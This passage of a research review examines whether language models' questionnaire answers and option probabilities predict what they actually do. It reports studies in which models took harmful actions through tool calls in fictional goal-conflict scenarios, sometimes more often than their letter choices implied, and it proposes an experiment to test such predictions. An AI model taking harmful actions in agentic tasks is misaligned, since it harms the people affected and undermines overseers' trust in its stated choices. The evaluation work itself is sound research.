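If w is 0.10 in one conflict and 0.40 in another, argmax selects refusal in both, but under this formula the predicted rate of harmful action is 13% in the first and 41% in the second. The choice of scorer would matter less for most conflicts, because 62 of the 252 had a probability near 0 and 135 had a probability near 1.

The formula also shows a limit of the logit view for rare choices. When w is 0.02, the formula predicts harmful action 5.3% of the time, and 3.3 of those percentage points come from cases in which the model first chose to refuse. This assumes that the averages apply to such a conflict, which may not be true.

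The experiment's design partly explains the close agreement. The letter was already in the transcript when the model acted, and the model followed it even when the researchers had inserted a letter it would rarely have chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the model sticks to a stated choice, but not that answers to a questionnaire predict actions in a new conversation.

For 94 of the conflicts, the researchers wrote fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to respond:

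| Form of response | Harmful, all responses | Harmful or refusal | Harmful, among those two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter (from probabilities) | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| One sentence | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| One tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |

The same scenarios thus led to harmful tool calls about twice as often as one would predict from the letter probabilities. Adding the fictional context had already shifted those probabilities, mostly toward refusal, but it preserved much of the order of the conflicts (rank correlation 0.69). Option probabilities may therefore be more useful for finding riskier situations than for predicting how often harm will occur.

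In a longer simulation, the model had to search a mailbox to discover the conflict, and the rate of harmful action fell to 2.8%. However, 84% of the runs ended with neither a harmful action nor a refusal, so the low rate doesn't show a strong tendency to refuse. About one in six of the remaining runs was harmful. A letter choice can't measure how often the model would do neither, because it forces the model to decide.

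### Ratings and written opinions

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* compares ratings with free writing on the same scenarios. The study describes governments restricting rights, for example by detaining people without charge. Models rated their support from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), and also wrote paragraphs that GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. For 20 English scenarios, the researchers compared both with the ratings of four graduate students, whose average was 2.86. These are the differences from that average for five of the 11 models:

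| Model | Direct rating | Written opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.04 | +0.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |

None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students in its direct ratings, but nine did in their written opinions. According to the study, a model can look well calibrated in a constrained test but diverge in more natural use.

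The significance tests exaggerate the contrast between ratings and written opinions, because Mistral Medium's difference of 0.39 in the ratings was not significant while its smaller difference of 0.28 in the written opinions was. Still, the average absolute difference was 0.22 for ratings and 0.44 for written opinions. The rank correlation between the models' order in the two formats was only about 0.01, although the direct ratings were so close together that small errors could have changed the models' order.

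The choice of scorer may have contributed to the contrast. The researchers usually scored direct ratings by expected value or sampling, but in the comparison with the students, every model's average direct rating is a multiple of 0.05, as an average of 20 whole-number ratings would be. Averages of expected values would almost never all be multiples of 0.05. The researchers therefore probably used one whole-number rating per scenario here, such as the most probable one, and compared it with an average over five written replies. Whole numbers would make the direct ratings noisier and significant differences harder to find. Using expected values might have narrowed the gap between the formats, but the choice of scorer is unlikely to explain why Claude was more accepting than the students in one format and much less accepting in the other.

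### Preferences and effort

A model's choices can also be highly consistent without affecting how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition.

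Judge models preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), where 50% would mean no effect. The writing models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when they were directly urged to try hard. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated cause.

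A preference could still affect other kinds of behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing economic games put less weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment than their answers to dedicated preference questions had suggested. A score that predicts one behaviour may not predict another, so researchers have to test it against each behaviour separately.

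### Testing a shift in the expected value

None of these studies shows that a shift seen only in the expected value predicts a shift in behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager come closest, because their formula predicts different rates of harmful action for conflicts with the same most probable letter. But they compared different conflicts in one unchanged model, and the transcript already contained the model's letter when it acted. Song and colleagues compared models before and after training and found that changes on the questionnaire didn't match changes in the replies, but they didn't separate shifts in the expected value from changes in the most probable answer.

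Verbosity would be a good trait for a direct test because a researcher can measure it by counting words. The researcher would train many versions of one model, some on long replies, some on first-person statements about being wordy, and some on unrelated text. Each kind of training would come in several amounts, with several random starting points. Every version would answer a verbosity questionnaire with balanced keying and several option orders, then reply to a few hundred ordinary requests in separate conversations at the same temperature.

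The analysis would keep only versions whose most probable answer stayed the same on every item, so the argmax score predicts no change for them. The researcher would then check whether the versions with the largest rise in expected value also write the longest replies. The versions compared must have had the same kind and amount of training. Otherwise, more training on long replies could raise both the expected value and the word count, and the questionnaire would seem to predict something the researcher already knew from the training. Repeating the analysis at matched entropy would show whether a change in certainty explains the result.

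The versions trained on statements about being wordy are an important control. If their expected values rise but their replies stay the same length, the score reflects a change in how the model describes itself. The case that the score measures a trait is much stronger if it predicts reply length in both groups.

The same design could test a rare behaviour but would need far more replies. A researcher would need about 1,140 independent replies from each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level.
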